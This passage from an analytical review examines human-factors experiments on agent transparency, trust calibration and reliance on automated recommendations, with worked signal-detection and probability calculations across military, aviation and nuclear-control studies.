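In Bhaskara's study, students accepted Plan A when it was right 87% of the time with the medium display and 89% with the high display. They rejected it when it was wrong 67% of the time with the medium display and 81% with the high display. The rates for the low display were about 76% and 55%, calculated from the improvements that Bhaskara gives. Showing the agent's reasoning significantly improved both rates, while adding predictions and uncertainty significantly improved only the rejection of wrong plans.

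The first two rows of the following table give these rates, and the other rows are calculations made here from the group averages.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| All recommendations accepted | 64% | 67% | 63% |
| Right decisions | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Accepted recommendations that were right | 74% | 81% | 89% |
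| Discrimination index, d′ | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The overall acceptance rate combines five missions in which the recommendation was right with three in which it was wrong. For the low display, students accepted 76% of the right recommendations and 45% of the wrong ones, so the overall rate is

(5/8 × 0.76) + (3/8 × 0.45) = 0.64.

This rate barely changed between displays. However, students made the right decision in about five and a half of eight missions with the low-transparency display and almost seven with the high-transparency one, so counting only acceptances would miss the effect of transparency on reliance. Always accepting Plan A would have been right in five missions. Mercado and colleagues also found no increase in response time or workload as transparency rose, so the improvement did not come from spending longer on each decision.

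Signal detection theory separates a person's willingness to accept recommendations from the ability to tell right ones from wrong ones. It assumes that each recommendation gives the student an impression of how good the plan is, and that the student accepts any plan whose impression exceeds some threshold. Right plans make a better impression on average, but some wrong plans make a better impression than some right ones. If the threshold drops, the student accepts more plans of both kinds. The student can accept more right plans and fewer wrong ones only by becoming better at telling them apart.

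The index d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures this separation in standard deviations:

d′ = *z*(share of right recommendations accepted) − *z*(share of wrong recommendations accepted).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the low display, *z*(0.76) is 0.71 and *z*(0.45) is −0.13, so d′ is about 0.8. For the high display, *z*(0.89) is 1.23 and *z*(0.19) is −0.88, so d′ is about 2.1. A student who accepted 64% of right plans and 64% of wrong ones would have a d′ of zero, despite accepting as many plans overall as the students using the low display.

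These values are approximate because they assume that both sets of impressions follow normal curves with the same spread, and because an index calculated from group averages can differ from the average of the students' own indices. Each student also saw only three wrong recommendations per display. An average of 67% could mean that most students caught two of the three, or that two-thirds caught all three and the rest caught none.

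Even so, the calculation helps rule out the possibility that students rejected more wrong plans simply because seeing so many uncertainties made them cautious. Caution would have reduced their acceptance of right plans too, but between the medium and high displays, acceptance fell from 33% to 19% for wrong plans and did not fall for right ones.

The same assumptions give the acceptance rate that would maximize correct decisions. With the low display it is about 75%, because five in eight recommendations were right and students had difficulty spotting the wrong ones. Students accepted 64%, which lowered their accuracy by less than one percentage point. The best rates for the medium and high displays are about 66% and 64%, within about a percentage point of the students' actual rates. Students' overall willingness to accept recommendations therefore suited the agent's reliability fairly well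 with all three displays. The low display's main weakness was that it gave students too little help in deciding which recommendations to reject.

Some of this research calls such results "trust calibration." The 2018 review reports that trust was best calibrated with the high display, and defines this as accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. In their 2014 model, Chen and colleagues similarly label every acceptance of a wrong recommendation as overtrust. But a student who could not tell good plans from bad ones would do best to accept them all, and would then "overtrust" in three of every eight missions despite having an accurate opinion of the agent. The acceptance rates measure reliance, so evidence about trust must come from the questionnaire.

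### Two trust scores and a doubtful explanation

Mercado and colleagues measured trust with the four-function questionnaire. Trust in information analysis did not differ significantly among the displays they tested, but trust in decision selection was higher with the high display than with the low one.

Accounts of the medium display disagree. Bhaskara reports that trust in decisions with this display did not differ significantly from trust with either of the other two. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, a chapter by members of the research team, reports that trust in decisions was higher with the high display than with both of the others. Neither account gives the average scores, so they establish the direction of the change but not its size.

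According to the chapter, the team analyzed only the trust ratings given after the first block of eight missions. Every student eventually used all three displays, but the trust comparison is between students who started with different ones. This kept experience with one display from influencing the rating of another. It also made the comparison less sensitive, because people use rating scales differently and each student contributed only one rating per function. The study could therefore have missed a modest difference in trust in the analysis.

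Mercado and colleagues had expected trust in the analysis to stay the same because the information that made the agent transparent was always accurate, even though the recommendations were sometimes wrong. Trust in the analysis did stay the same. But trust in decisions rose even though the reliability of the recommendations also stayed the same, at five in eight, so reliability alone does not explain the rise.

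A constant score does not show that trust in the analysis was well calibrated either. Students would have given similar ratings with every display whether they recognized that the information was accurate or paid no attention to its accuracy. Those who started with the low display had seen little of the agent's analysis, so they had little basis for rating it. Mercado and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of the information, as a test of calibration would require, but they could still compare trust in the analysis with trust in the decisions. The information was always accurate and the recommendations were right 63% of the time, so well-calibrated students should have trusted the analysis more. The results reported by Bhaskara and in the chapter compare displays with each other, so they do not show whether students did.

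The analysis may also have been imperfect. The agent displayed accurate information, but it ranked the plans without information about the commander's current intent or the latest intelligence. Leaving out a decisive fact can make an assessment wrong for the mission even if every statement in it is true. In the four-function scheme, the original failure was arguably in information acquisition, and the team did not analyze trust in that function. A student would have had good reason to give the analysis a low score for being incomplete.

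### Why trust in decisions might rise

Students may have judged the agent by the plans they carried out. With the low display, 74% of the recommendations they accepted were right, compared with 89% with the high display. The students had become better at filtering out the agent's mistakes, but the agent itself had not improved. A student who learned how the accepted plans turned out and thought less about the rejected ones could believe that the agent made better decisions.

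Students may instead have trusted the agent more because its mistakes did less damage. They carried out a wrong Plan A in about 17% of missions with the low display and 7% with the high one. If trust is the attitude that a system will help achieve a goal, an agent whose errors are easy to catch deserves more trust than one that errs as often but whose errors are hidden. The higher score would then be reasonable, but it would be a poor measure of how often students thought the recommendations were right.

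Alternatively, detailed explanations may simply make an agent look competent. Students also rated the medium and high displays as more usable than the low one. The decision subscale includes a statement about whether the system provides appropriate information when suggesting or making decisions, and a fuller display could directly increase agreement with that statement. However, the analysis subscale has a matching statement, and that subscale's overall score did not rise significantly.

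Another explanation, from the 2018 review, is that people trust an agent more when it shows its uncertainty, because this indicates that it can recognize its limits. The experiment cannot test this, because the high display added both predictions and uncertainty, and either one or the combination could have raised the score.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking students after each block how many of the eight recommendations had been right. If the answers rose from five to seven as the display became more detailed, students would have formed a false impression of the agent's reliability. If the answers stayed near five while trust rose, students probably valued something else, such as the chance to catch a mistake.

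Extra information can raise trust without improving decisions, as it did with RoboLeader, another agent from the same laboratory. RoboLeader recommended route changes to students guiding a simulated convoy. One version gave only the recommendation, a second added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also gave the age of the fog report. Bhaskara reports that students accepted the fewest wrong recommendations from the second version, but trusted that version least and the third significantly more. The 2018 review suggests that the age of a report was hard to interpret. Better use of the agent went with lower trust in this study, but with higher trust in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues.

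### A follow-up on base defense

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, report a follow-up in which participants again defended a base by managing a team of unmanned vehicles. One display showed only basic information, a second added reasoning, and a third also added the uncertainties in the plans. Participants made better decisions with the more transparent displays and did not report significantly more workload, but they took longer to respond.

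The 2018 review and Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, are earlier accounts of the follow-up and describe a different set of displays. In these accounts, all three displays included reasoning, the second added predictions, and the third added both predictions and uncertainty. This design addresses the main ambiguity in the first experiment by separating uncertainty from prediction. However, no display showed only the basic plan, so the design cannot show what reasoning contributes. The trust results below come from accounts that describe this set of displays.

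The new interface moved most of the explanation to an area below the map. Sliding bars showed how each plan was likely to do on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. Short statements gave the reasons for each plan, then the predicted results. The fullest display also listed the agent's uncertainties and assumptions. For example, it might show that the length of a search for a man was unknown and that the plan assumed he would be found quickly. A participant who had received a message suggesting otherwise would then know which assumption to question.

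Participants made the best choices with this fullest display. Barnes and colleagues report that the improvement was clearest in rejecting wrong recommendations, as it had been when Mercado and colleagues added predictions and uncertainty together. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* reports that participants accepted correct recommendations and rejected wrong ones significantly more often with the fullest display than with the one that showed only reasoning. They also took longer to use it.

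The team again scored trust in the two functions separately, this time tracking it throughout the experiment and adjusting for participants' existing attitudes. The chapter reports that trust in both functions differed significantly among the displays. Participants trusted the agent's analysis most when the display included uncertainty, and its decisions most when the display included predictions but not uncertainty. In both experiments the agent's top recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions, so trust in its decisions again varied while their reliability did not.

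Other accounts describe the result differently. The 2018 review mentions only the rise in trust in the analysis, and Barnes and colleagues say that displaying uncertainty did not significantly improve subjective trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), which discusses two transparency studies, likewise reports that trust rose with transparency but stopped rising once the interface showed uncertainty. The last two accounts may be compatible with the chapter's if they refer to trust overall or to trust in decisions. But they mean that the evidence for a rise in trust in the analysis depends on how the researchers divided and analyzed the scores.

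If that rise is real, it weakens the explanation that Mercado and colleagues gave for their constant analysis score, because it suggests that trust in an agent's analysis can change when the agent shows more of it, without any reported change in its accuracy. Predictions and stated uncertainties are arguably products of analysis too, so participants who saw them may have had more to judge. But the two experiments differed in their interfaces, displays and timing of trust measurements, and any of these could explain why trust in the analysis changed in only one.

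Participants trusted the agent's decisions most when the display did not include uncertainty information, which also counts against the idea that people trust an agent's decisions more when it reports uncertainty. They rated usability highest without that information and lowest with it, yet they made their best decisions with it. A designer who chose the display by asking people how much they trusted the agent's recommendations would have removed the information that most helped them catch wrong recommendations.

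## Watching a squad robot make mistakes

The mission planning agent was right equally often with every display, so those experiments could not test whether trust changes with reliability. *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) varied both reliability and transparency. Participants watched a simulated infantry squad that included a small ground robot, which in some runs misread an event and acted wrongly. The experiment was the last in the US Army's Autonomous Squad Member project, for which Boyce and colleagues had earlier tested displays on 45 students.

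### What participants saw

The squad and its robot moved along a training course and responded to events. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), an announcement of the results, explains that the soldiers always responded correctly and the robot occasionally did not. Participants could therefore judge the robot's responses against the soldiers', while students in the mission planning experiments had no such standard of correct behavior.

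Wright, Chen and Lakhmani showed each participant all four combinations of two levels of robot reliability and two levels of transparency. The less transparent robot showed its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcome. The more transparent one also showed the logic underlying its decisions. While following the squad, participants watched the surroundings for targets. The researchers measured participants' target detection, workload, awareness of the situation, trust in the robot and impressions of it. Participants also predicted the robot's future reliability and rated their confidence in that prediction.

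### After an error

Participants trusted the robot less after seeing it make an error. They also rated its reliability lower, and these ratings recovered slowly over later error-free events. Their confidence in their own assessments stayed low for the rest of the trials. Neither reliability nor transparency affected target detection, workload or situation awareness.

The Army Research Laboratory compares people who saw an error with "participants who never saw an error." But every participant saw every combination, so all of them had watched the unreliable robot by the end. The comparison is presumably between runs of the course or between stages of the experiment. Because the effects of seeing an error lasted, a participant who met the unreliable robot first may have carried some doubt over to the reliable one, which would make the measured difference between the two robots too small.

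Slow recovery of trust after an error can be reasonable, because a careful observer's estimate of reliability would also recover slowly. One standard way to estimate reliability from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to it. After ten correct responses the estimate is 11/12, or 92%. If one of the ten was wrong, it is 10/12, or 83%. Ten more correct responses raise this second estimate to 20/22, or 91%, but an observer who has seen 20 correct responses and no errors should still be more confident, with an estimate of 95%. The uncertainty in the estimate also stays higher after an error. Under the same assumptions, its standard deviation after ten responses is about 8 percentage points with a perfect record and 10 with one error, and after 20 responses it is about 4 and 6.

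A well-calibrated observer would therefore also show lower ratings, slow recovery and reduced confidence. Participants could still have overreacted, for example by lowering their estimate by 40 points after a single error. The laboratory's announcement gives the direction of each change but not its size, so it doesn't show whether they did.

Trust sometimes recovers quickly. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) compared how participants of different ages responded to errors by robots that helped with bathing and feeding.

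Ratings of the bathing robot's reliability, technical competence and understandability all fell when errors first appeared. They then rose almost to their original level, although the robot kept making mistakes. It is unclear why they rose, but participants may have seen the bathing robot's errors as less severe than the feeding robot's. The squad robot's ratings also recovered, but its performance was improving at the time.

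### Which function failed

Suppose the squad meets a civilian truck. The soldiers let it pass, but the robot mistakes it for a hostile vehicle and hides behind a wall. Hiding would have been the right response to a hostile vehicle, so the robot analyzed the situation badly and then chose sensibly. A participant who sees only the robot hiding cannot tell which step went wrong. The camera may have missed the truck's markings, the software may have misjudged what the camera recorded, the robot may have chosen badly, or its motors may have carried out a different command from the one it chose. Each of these errors would be a failure of a different one of the four functions.

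A drop in trust in every function can therefore be a reasonable response to one error, or it can be a halo effect, in which one strong impression affects a person's judgment of unrelated qualities. An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An observer believes that the robot's analysis is equally likely to be good (right 95% of the time) or mediocre (right 70% of the time). The observer believes the same about its choice of action when the analysis is right, and treats the two as independent. A wrong analysis always leads to a wrong action.

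If both functions are good, the robot acts wrongly 9.75% of the time. If only one is good, the figure is 33.5%, and if neither is, 51%. After one wrong action with no known cause, the probability that the analysis is good falls from 50% to

(9.75 + 33.5) / (9.75 + 33.5 + 33.5 + 51) = 34%.

The observer's estimate of how often the analysis is right falls from 82.5% to 78.5%. The estimate for the choice of action falls by the same amount, because the observer has no reason to blame one function more than the other. The table also shows what the observer should believe if they know the cause.

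| What the observer has learned | Analysis right | Choice right after a right analysis | Action right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 82.5% | 82.5% | 68.1% |
| The robot acted wrongly, cause unknown | 78.5% | 78.5% | 61.3% |
| It misread the event | 73.6% | 82.5% | 60.7% |
| It read the event correctly and chose badly | 84.4% | 73.6% | 62.1% |

The robot in the experiment misread events, as in the third row. Participants who understood this had good reason to trust its analysis less, but no new reason to doubt how it chose actions once it had read an event correctly. They still had reason to expect fewer right actions overall, because its actions depended on its analysis. The questionnaire's phrase "suggesting or making decisions" could refer to how the robot chose actions or to how often its actions were right. A lower decision score after a misreading could therefore reflect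 either careful reasoning or a halo effect.

The error in the last row would separate them better. The robot's display would correctly identify the truck as civilian, but the robot would hide anyway. Trust in its analysis should rise slightly, because participants have seen one more correct reading. If that trust fell, the bad choice would have damaged trust in the analysis even though the analysis was right. An experimenter could add the reverse case, in which the robot misreads the truck but happens to do the right thing, to see whether people lower their trust in the analysis when no bad outcome draws attention to the misreading.

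Some of the results suggest a halo effect. Participants rated the unreliable robot as less intelligent and less safe than the reliable one, which is reasonable for a machine that misreads events. They also rated it as less likable and less animate, though misreading events is poor evidence for either. These ratings don't show whether losing trust in the robot's analysis also lowers trust in its decisions. Testing that requires trust scores for each function before and after an error, but the laboratory's announcement reports the loss of trust only for the robot as a whole.

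### What the robot's explanations changed

According to the announcement, transparency about the robot's underlying logic raised trust only in its collecting or filtering of information (information acquisition in the four-function scheme), not in its analysis or decisions. In the first mission planning experiment, by contrast, a fuller display had raised trust in decisions.

The effect is surprising here because the added information concerned how the robot reasoned. Perhaps seeing that reasoning also showed participants which details the robot had noticed, and so reassured them about its sensors. The effect could also be due to chance. If a display has no effect on any of four independent scores, the probability that at least one comparison will pass the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The probability is lower if the scores rise and fall together.

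The laboratory suggests that detailed explanations may reduce some effects of unreliable automation. To show this, researchers would have to find that trust fell less after an error when the robot explained more. A higher trust score for the more transparent robot would not be enough, because it could equally come from runs without errors.

Wright, Chen and Lakhmani conclude that reliability may influence people's perceptions more strongly than transparency does. That comparison depends on how much the experiment varied reliability and transparency. Even the less transparent robot gave reasons and expected outcomes, so the difference in transparency was fairly small. Transparency might have looked more important if the experiment had included a robot that explained nothing.

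Earlier experiments in the project compared larger differences in transparency. Boyce and colleagues gave one group of students icons for the state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. A second group also saw zones on the map where shelling, jamming or rough ground could hinder the robot. A third group saw the zones, the uncertainty about them and predictions of the robot's later condition. On an 11-statement trust scale, the average fell from 54.6 before the task to 52.7 after it in the first group, rose from 57.2 to 60.7 in the second, and fell from 61.5 to 60.1 in the third. The change in trust differed statistically significantly across the three groups (p = 0.045), but not between any two of them. On another scale, students estimated what percentage of the time the robot would act as desired, and the change in their estimates did not differ significantly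 between groups.

These are the students' average scores on the four-function form, as Boyce and colleagues give them in their text.

| Function | Status only | Status and zones | Predictions and uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 1.93 | 2.97 | 2.25 |
| Analyzing information | 1.84 | 2.94 | 2.48 |
| Making decisions | 1.40 | 2.35 | 1.68 |
| Executing actions | 1.65 | 2.59 | 2.60 |

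Trust in every function was 0.94 to 1.10 higher with the zones added, which looks like a change in the students' general opinion of the robot. But the averages in the report's summary table conflict with these figures, showing a rise of 10.8 points for analysis and only 4.6 for decisions. Whether the display affected the functions differently depends on which averages are right. Students may also have given decisions low scores because the robot was an icon that followed a fixed path, so they saw it decide very little.

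The third group seems to have made little use of its extra information. When asked which parts of the display they found useful, 12 of the 15 students named the icons for the robot's current state, and none named the predictions.

A later experiment found more benefit from showing predictions. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) compared four displays as the squad followed a route with obstacles. Trust and situation awareness were highest when the robot showed its plans, reasons and predictions. Bhaskara reports that adding uncertainty to the display did not raise trust further. The robot's reliability was the same throughout, so these differences in trust, like those in mission planning, did not come from differences in reliability.

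### Judging without having to act

Participants in the 2020 experiment monitored and evaluated the robot. They did not have to accept its assessments, follow its advice or correct its actions, and its errors had no consequences for them. The experiment therefore measured trust but not reliance. The robot's errors did not affect participants' target detection, but this was a separate task, so the result does not show whether errors would have made people rely on the robot less.

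Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022) gave people more to do in a later experiment from the same laboratory, reported in *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*. The 32 participants watched a road while a robot searched a building. The robot classified each person who entered the area as dangerous or not, and as passing by or trying to get into the building. It then asked the participant to confirm or correct this assessment. The robot told about half of the participants whether it agreed with their answer, and gave the others no reply.

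Scores on the four-function form did not differ between the two styles, overall or for any function, although the researchers had expected a robot that could contradict people to lose much of their trust. Heavier traffic made no difference to the scores either. With groups of 17 and 15, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference between styles only if it was large, about one standard deviation.

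This experiment's procedure comes closer to isolating the analysis function. When the robot calls a passerby dangerous, the participant can identify a mistaken assessment before any action follows from it. However, the experiment did not compare robots of different reliability. A further experiment could vary how often the assessments are wrong and, separately, how often the robot responds badly to a correct one. That would show whether people who have to catch the errors also lower their trust in the function that caused them.

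## Choosing targets with imperfect information or imperfect recommendations

Participants in a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had to make decisions themselves, whereas people who watched the squad robot lost nothing when it made a mistake. In a simulation of military command and control, participants had to decide quickly which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit to send, with help from an aid that was sometimes wrong. The main results concern the speed and accuracy of these decisions, although the experiment is often cited as evidence about trust in information and decision automation.

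### Four aids and two levels of reliability

The researchers tested four aids with eighteen participants. One aid, information automation, displayed data about the possible pairings of units and left the choice to the participant. The other three were forms of decision automation that narrowed the options to different degrees, from a prioritized list to a single recommended pairing. The aids were right on 80% of trials at the higher reliability level and 60% at the lower one. The researchers measured the accuracy and speed of targeting decisions and performance on a second task. They also collected ratings of workload, trust and self-confidence.

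Participants decided faster with correct automation than without help. At the higher reliability level, automation errors reduced accuracy more with all three forms of decision automation than with information automation. At the lower level, errors reduced accuracy with both types. The researchers advised designers who cannot guarantee fully reliable recommendations to instead provide information automation or other tools for inspecting the raw data.

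Pak and colleagues cite the experiment to support their hypothesis that people trust decision automation more, and as an example of overtrust. However, the results in the experiment's abstract all concern decision time and accuracy, and trust appears only in the list of ratings. These results do not show that participants trusted decision automation more, or that their trust failed to respond to reliability.

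Too much trust would not easily explain the results at the lower level of reliability either. People should trust an aid that is 60% reliable less than one that is 80% reliable, check it more often and so lose less when it is wrong. Yet errors in the information display did clear harm at the lower level, and the display no longer had an advantage over decision automation. Perhaps participants knew that many displays were wrong but could not tell which ones to ignore.

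### Skipping the data, or receiving a wrong answer

The usual explanation for why wrong recommendations harm performance more than wrong information is that a recommendation lets people skip comparing the pairings. Participants using information automation still have to make that comparison, and may notice that a distance in the list does not match the map. Participants given a recommended pairing can respond without looking at the map, and may do so to save time, whether or not they trust the aid.

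But a participant who accepts a wrong recommendation without checking it will choose badly, while one who accepts a wrong distance may still choose well, because the error may not change which pairing is best. Wrong recommendations could therefore do more harm even if people relied on both aids equally.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose participants use either aid without checking its output on 60% of trials. On the other 40%, they work from the raw data and are right 80% of the time. When they follow a recommendation without checking it, they always choose correctly if it is correct and never if it is wrong. When they use information without checking it, they choose correctly 90% of the time if it is correct and 40% if it is wrong.

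| | Information aid | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Output used without checking | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy when the aid is right | 86% | 92% |
| Accuracy when the aid is wrong | 56% | 32% |
| Cost of an error | 30 points | 60 points |
| Overall accuracy if the aid is right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy if the aid is right 60% of the time | 74% | 68% |

An error by the decision aid costs twice as much, although participants rely on both aids equally. In general,

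cost of an error = *q* × (*a* − *b*),

where *q* is the share of trials on which people use the output without checking, *a* is their accuracy when they do this with correct output, and *b* is their accuracy when they do it with wrong output. For the decision aid, *a* − *b* is 1, so the cost equals *q*. For the information aid it is 0.5, so the cost is half of *q*. A researcher who used the cost of errors to compare reliance would conclude that participants relied on the decision aid twice as much. In fact, participants could check the decision aid far more often, relying on it for only 30% of trials, and errors by the two aids would then cost the same.

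The example also shows why the advice to avoid imperfect recommendations may be too strict. The two aids lead to the same overall accuracy when they are right 80% of the time, and the decision aid does better when both are right more often. If both were right 99% of the time, participants would choose correctly on about 91% of trials with the decision aid and 86% with the information aid. A designer might still prefer the information aid if following a wrong recommendation could be disastrous, but that preference would depend on the consequences of errors, not on which aid people trust more.

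Researchers could test the two explanations by recording how often people inspect the raw data with each aid. They could also make a wrong information display point to one wrong choice, so that accepting it without checking does as much harm as accepting a wrong recommendation. If wrong recommendations still do more harm, people are probably checking them less.

### Pilots told about ice, or told what to do

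An earlier flight simulator experiment came close to this second test. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared three groups of nine pilots. One group had a status display, which showed where ice was building up on the aircraft. Another had a command display, which gave instructions for responding to the ice. The baseline group had neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing, and the displays were accurate in some and inaccurate in others. The experiment also varied when the icing began, how familiar it was, and whether the pilot was using the autopilot.

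Both displays helped pilots handle the icing when the displays were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots did worse than the baseline group, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Pilots could do worse with an inaccurate aid than with an accurate one simply because they lose useful help. If they also do worse than the baseline group, the wrong output misled them.

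Icing also reduces one difference between information and recommendations. A pilot recovers from a stall caused by ice on the tail in nearly the opposite way from one caused by ice on the wings, so a status display that shows the wrong location points a trained pilot toward a specific wrong action, much as a wrong command does. This makes it harder to explain the extra harm from wrong commands only by the fact that they suggest a specific wrong action.

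Pilots with a status display still had to work out a response, which may have given them a chance to notice that the reported ice did not match how the aircraft was handling. The greater losses in unfamiliar icing fit this explanation, since pilots who know a condition less well have less to check the display against. But the experiment had only nine pilots per group, so its estimate of how much the type of display matters is imprecise. It also compared how well pilots flew, which may differ between displays even if pilots trusted both equally.

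### The boundary between analysis and choice

A 2014 meta-analysis combined results from 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. Three of its four authors later summarized and defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when a system takes over later functions or does more of the work within one function. The "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.

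Few of the original experiments reported conventional effect sizes, so the researchers used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. They ranked the aids in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by participants' performance. Tau is 1 if more automation always went with better performance and −1 if it always went with worse performance. Two aids received different performance ranks only if performance with them differed by a statistically significant amount. An experiment with two aids can therefore score only −1, 0 or 1, and even a small difference can produce a score of −1 if it is statistically significant.

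| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Six of the experiments compared aids on opposite sides of the boundary between information analysis and decision selection. In these, tau was 0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when automation partly or fully chooses the action. They suggested that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, and so better prepared to take over.

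The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from only two of the six experiments, which scored −0.82 and −1, and two of the meta-analysts, Onnasch and Manzey, helped run both. The other four experiments, including the targeting and icing studies, did not measure performance after a breakdown.

The meta-analysis also measured performance after breakdowns, in which the aid stops working and the person has to do the task manually. In the targeting and icing studies, the aids kept working but gave wrong output. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a possible sign of lost situation awareness, not as poor performance after a breakdown, and its situation awareness figures do not include the targeting experiment. That experiment appears only in the results for performance with working automation (0.84), performance on a second task (0.71) and workload (−0.33). The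 meta-analysis therefore does not confirm that wrong recommendations harm performance more than wrong information does.

The breakdowns help explain why recommendations can do harm. An aid that has stopped working cannot suggest a wrong answer, so any harm after a breakdown must have another cause, such as the user losing track of the situation. The two experiments suggest that this can happen when people hand over the choice of action. It could happen even to people who trusted both types of aid equally, because the type that recommends actions left them less to do.

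### Whether professionals behave the same way

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis tested students on simplified tasks. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) argues that these results may not predict how operators behave in complex workplaces. It notes that only four of the 18 experiments included participants who were not students, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise.

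The four experiments have tau values of −0.82, 0, 0 and 1 for performance with working automation. These average 0.05, compared with about 0.66 for the 12 student experiments that measured the same outcome. The meta-analysts found no effect of participants' experience, but four experiments with such different results can't show whether the lumberjack effect holds for professionals.

The value of 1 is for the icing experiment and reflects only how well pilots flew when the automation worked. The experiment's results with inaccurate displays are direct evidence that wrong recommendations can harm professionals' performance in a realistic simulator. The table that Jamieson and Skraaning use to argue that evidence from complex work is weak does not include these results.

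Their criticism is also practical. They describe airlines that defined levels of automation for their pilots on a single scale, then abandoned the definitions because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that don't fit one scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found such levels useful, and nobody said yes. A model too crude to guide cockpit design may still be right that wrong recommendations are harmful, but these examples are a reason not to treat "decision automation" as one thing with one effect.

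Jamieson and Skraaning then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator, either manually or with one of three degrees of automated support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The predicted changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

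Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. The automated support itself kept working, and an aid that helps operators manage faults could well improve their handling of one.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various plant readings were, not what the readings currently showed. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
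- Operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- With eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect differences in performance after the failure.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains in normal operation came with losses after a failure.

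The first objection matters most for comparing analysis with decisions. The crews never received a wrong automated recommendation, so the experiment could not show how much harm one would do. The experiment is still useful evidence that more automation does not always make professionals less aware of what is happening. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators, and they consider its relevance to complex workplaces an open question.

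Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their skeptical conclusion. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that researchers disagree about which events count as automation failures, and used three aviation safety events to challenge a narrow definition. Although a broad definition may suit a study of overall safety, a study of trust in separate functions needs a narrower one, because a stuck valve is not evidence of how reliable an aid's analysis or recommendations are.

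The critics' point about students is also relevant to a recent claim about generative AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) describes such tools as automating all four functions at once. It treats their effect on untrained users as an open question because the classic effects, including the lumberjack effect, "were established exclusively in trained operators." That claim is hard to reconcile with a meta-analysis based mainly on students, unless a short practice session counts as training. But these students did narrow tasks for which the researchers knew the right answer, so the results may not apply to people who use a chatbot for many kinds of work.

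### Measuring trust through behavior

The meta-analysis does not include trust among its outcomes, so its results cannot show which function people trust more. The same errors may also affect performance and trust differently. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) reports a separate experiment in which controllers looked for conflicts between aircraft. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than they did manually. When the automation was imperfect, their performance worsened and they felt more confident about working without it.

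The same study found no differences in trust ratings, but its abstract is unclear about whether the comparison was between reliable and imperfect automation or between kinds of air traffic. If it was between reliable and imperfect automation, reliability affected the controllers' performance and self-confidence but not their trust. Such controllers might use the aid less because they trusted themselves more.

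Some researchers infer trust directly from behavior. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that estimates a user's trust and adjusts how much information an aid displays. They argue that repeatedly interrupting people with questionnaires is impractical, and they cite earlier studies that found a strong correlation between trust and compliance (agreeing with a recommendation). Their model therefore assumes that compliance depends only on trust.

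Their task shows how this assumption can be false. Participants searched buildings as quickly as possible, and a robot recommended light or heavy armor depending on whether it had detected gunmen. A search took 3 seconds in light armor and 7 in heavy armor, but meeting gunmen in light armor added 20 seconds. If *p* is the probability that gunmen are present, a search in light armor takes an average of 3 + 20*p* seconds, so heavy armor is faster on average when *p* is above 20%.

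Suppose that the robot is right 75% of the time, both when it reports gunmen and when it reports that a building is clear. After an all-clear, there is still a 25% chance of gunmen, so light armor would take an average of 8 seconds and heavy armor 7. After a warning, light armor would take an average of 18 seconds. A participant who knows exactly how reliable the robot is should therefore wear heavy armor every time, which means accepting every warning and rejecting every all-clear. The model could only represent this difference as a change in trust, even though the participant's opinion of the robot never changed.

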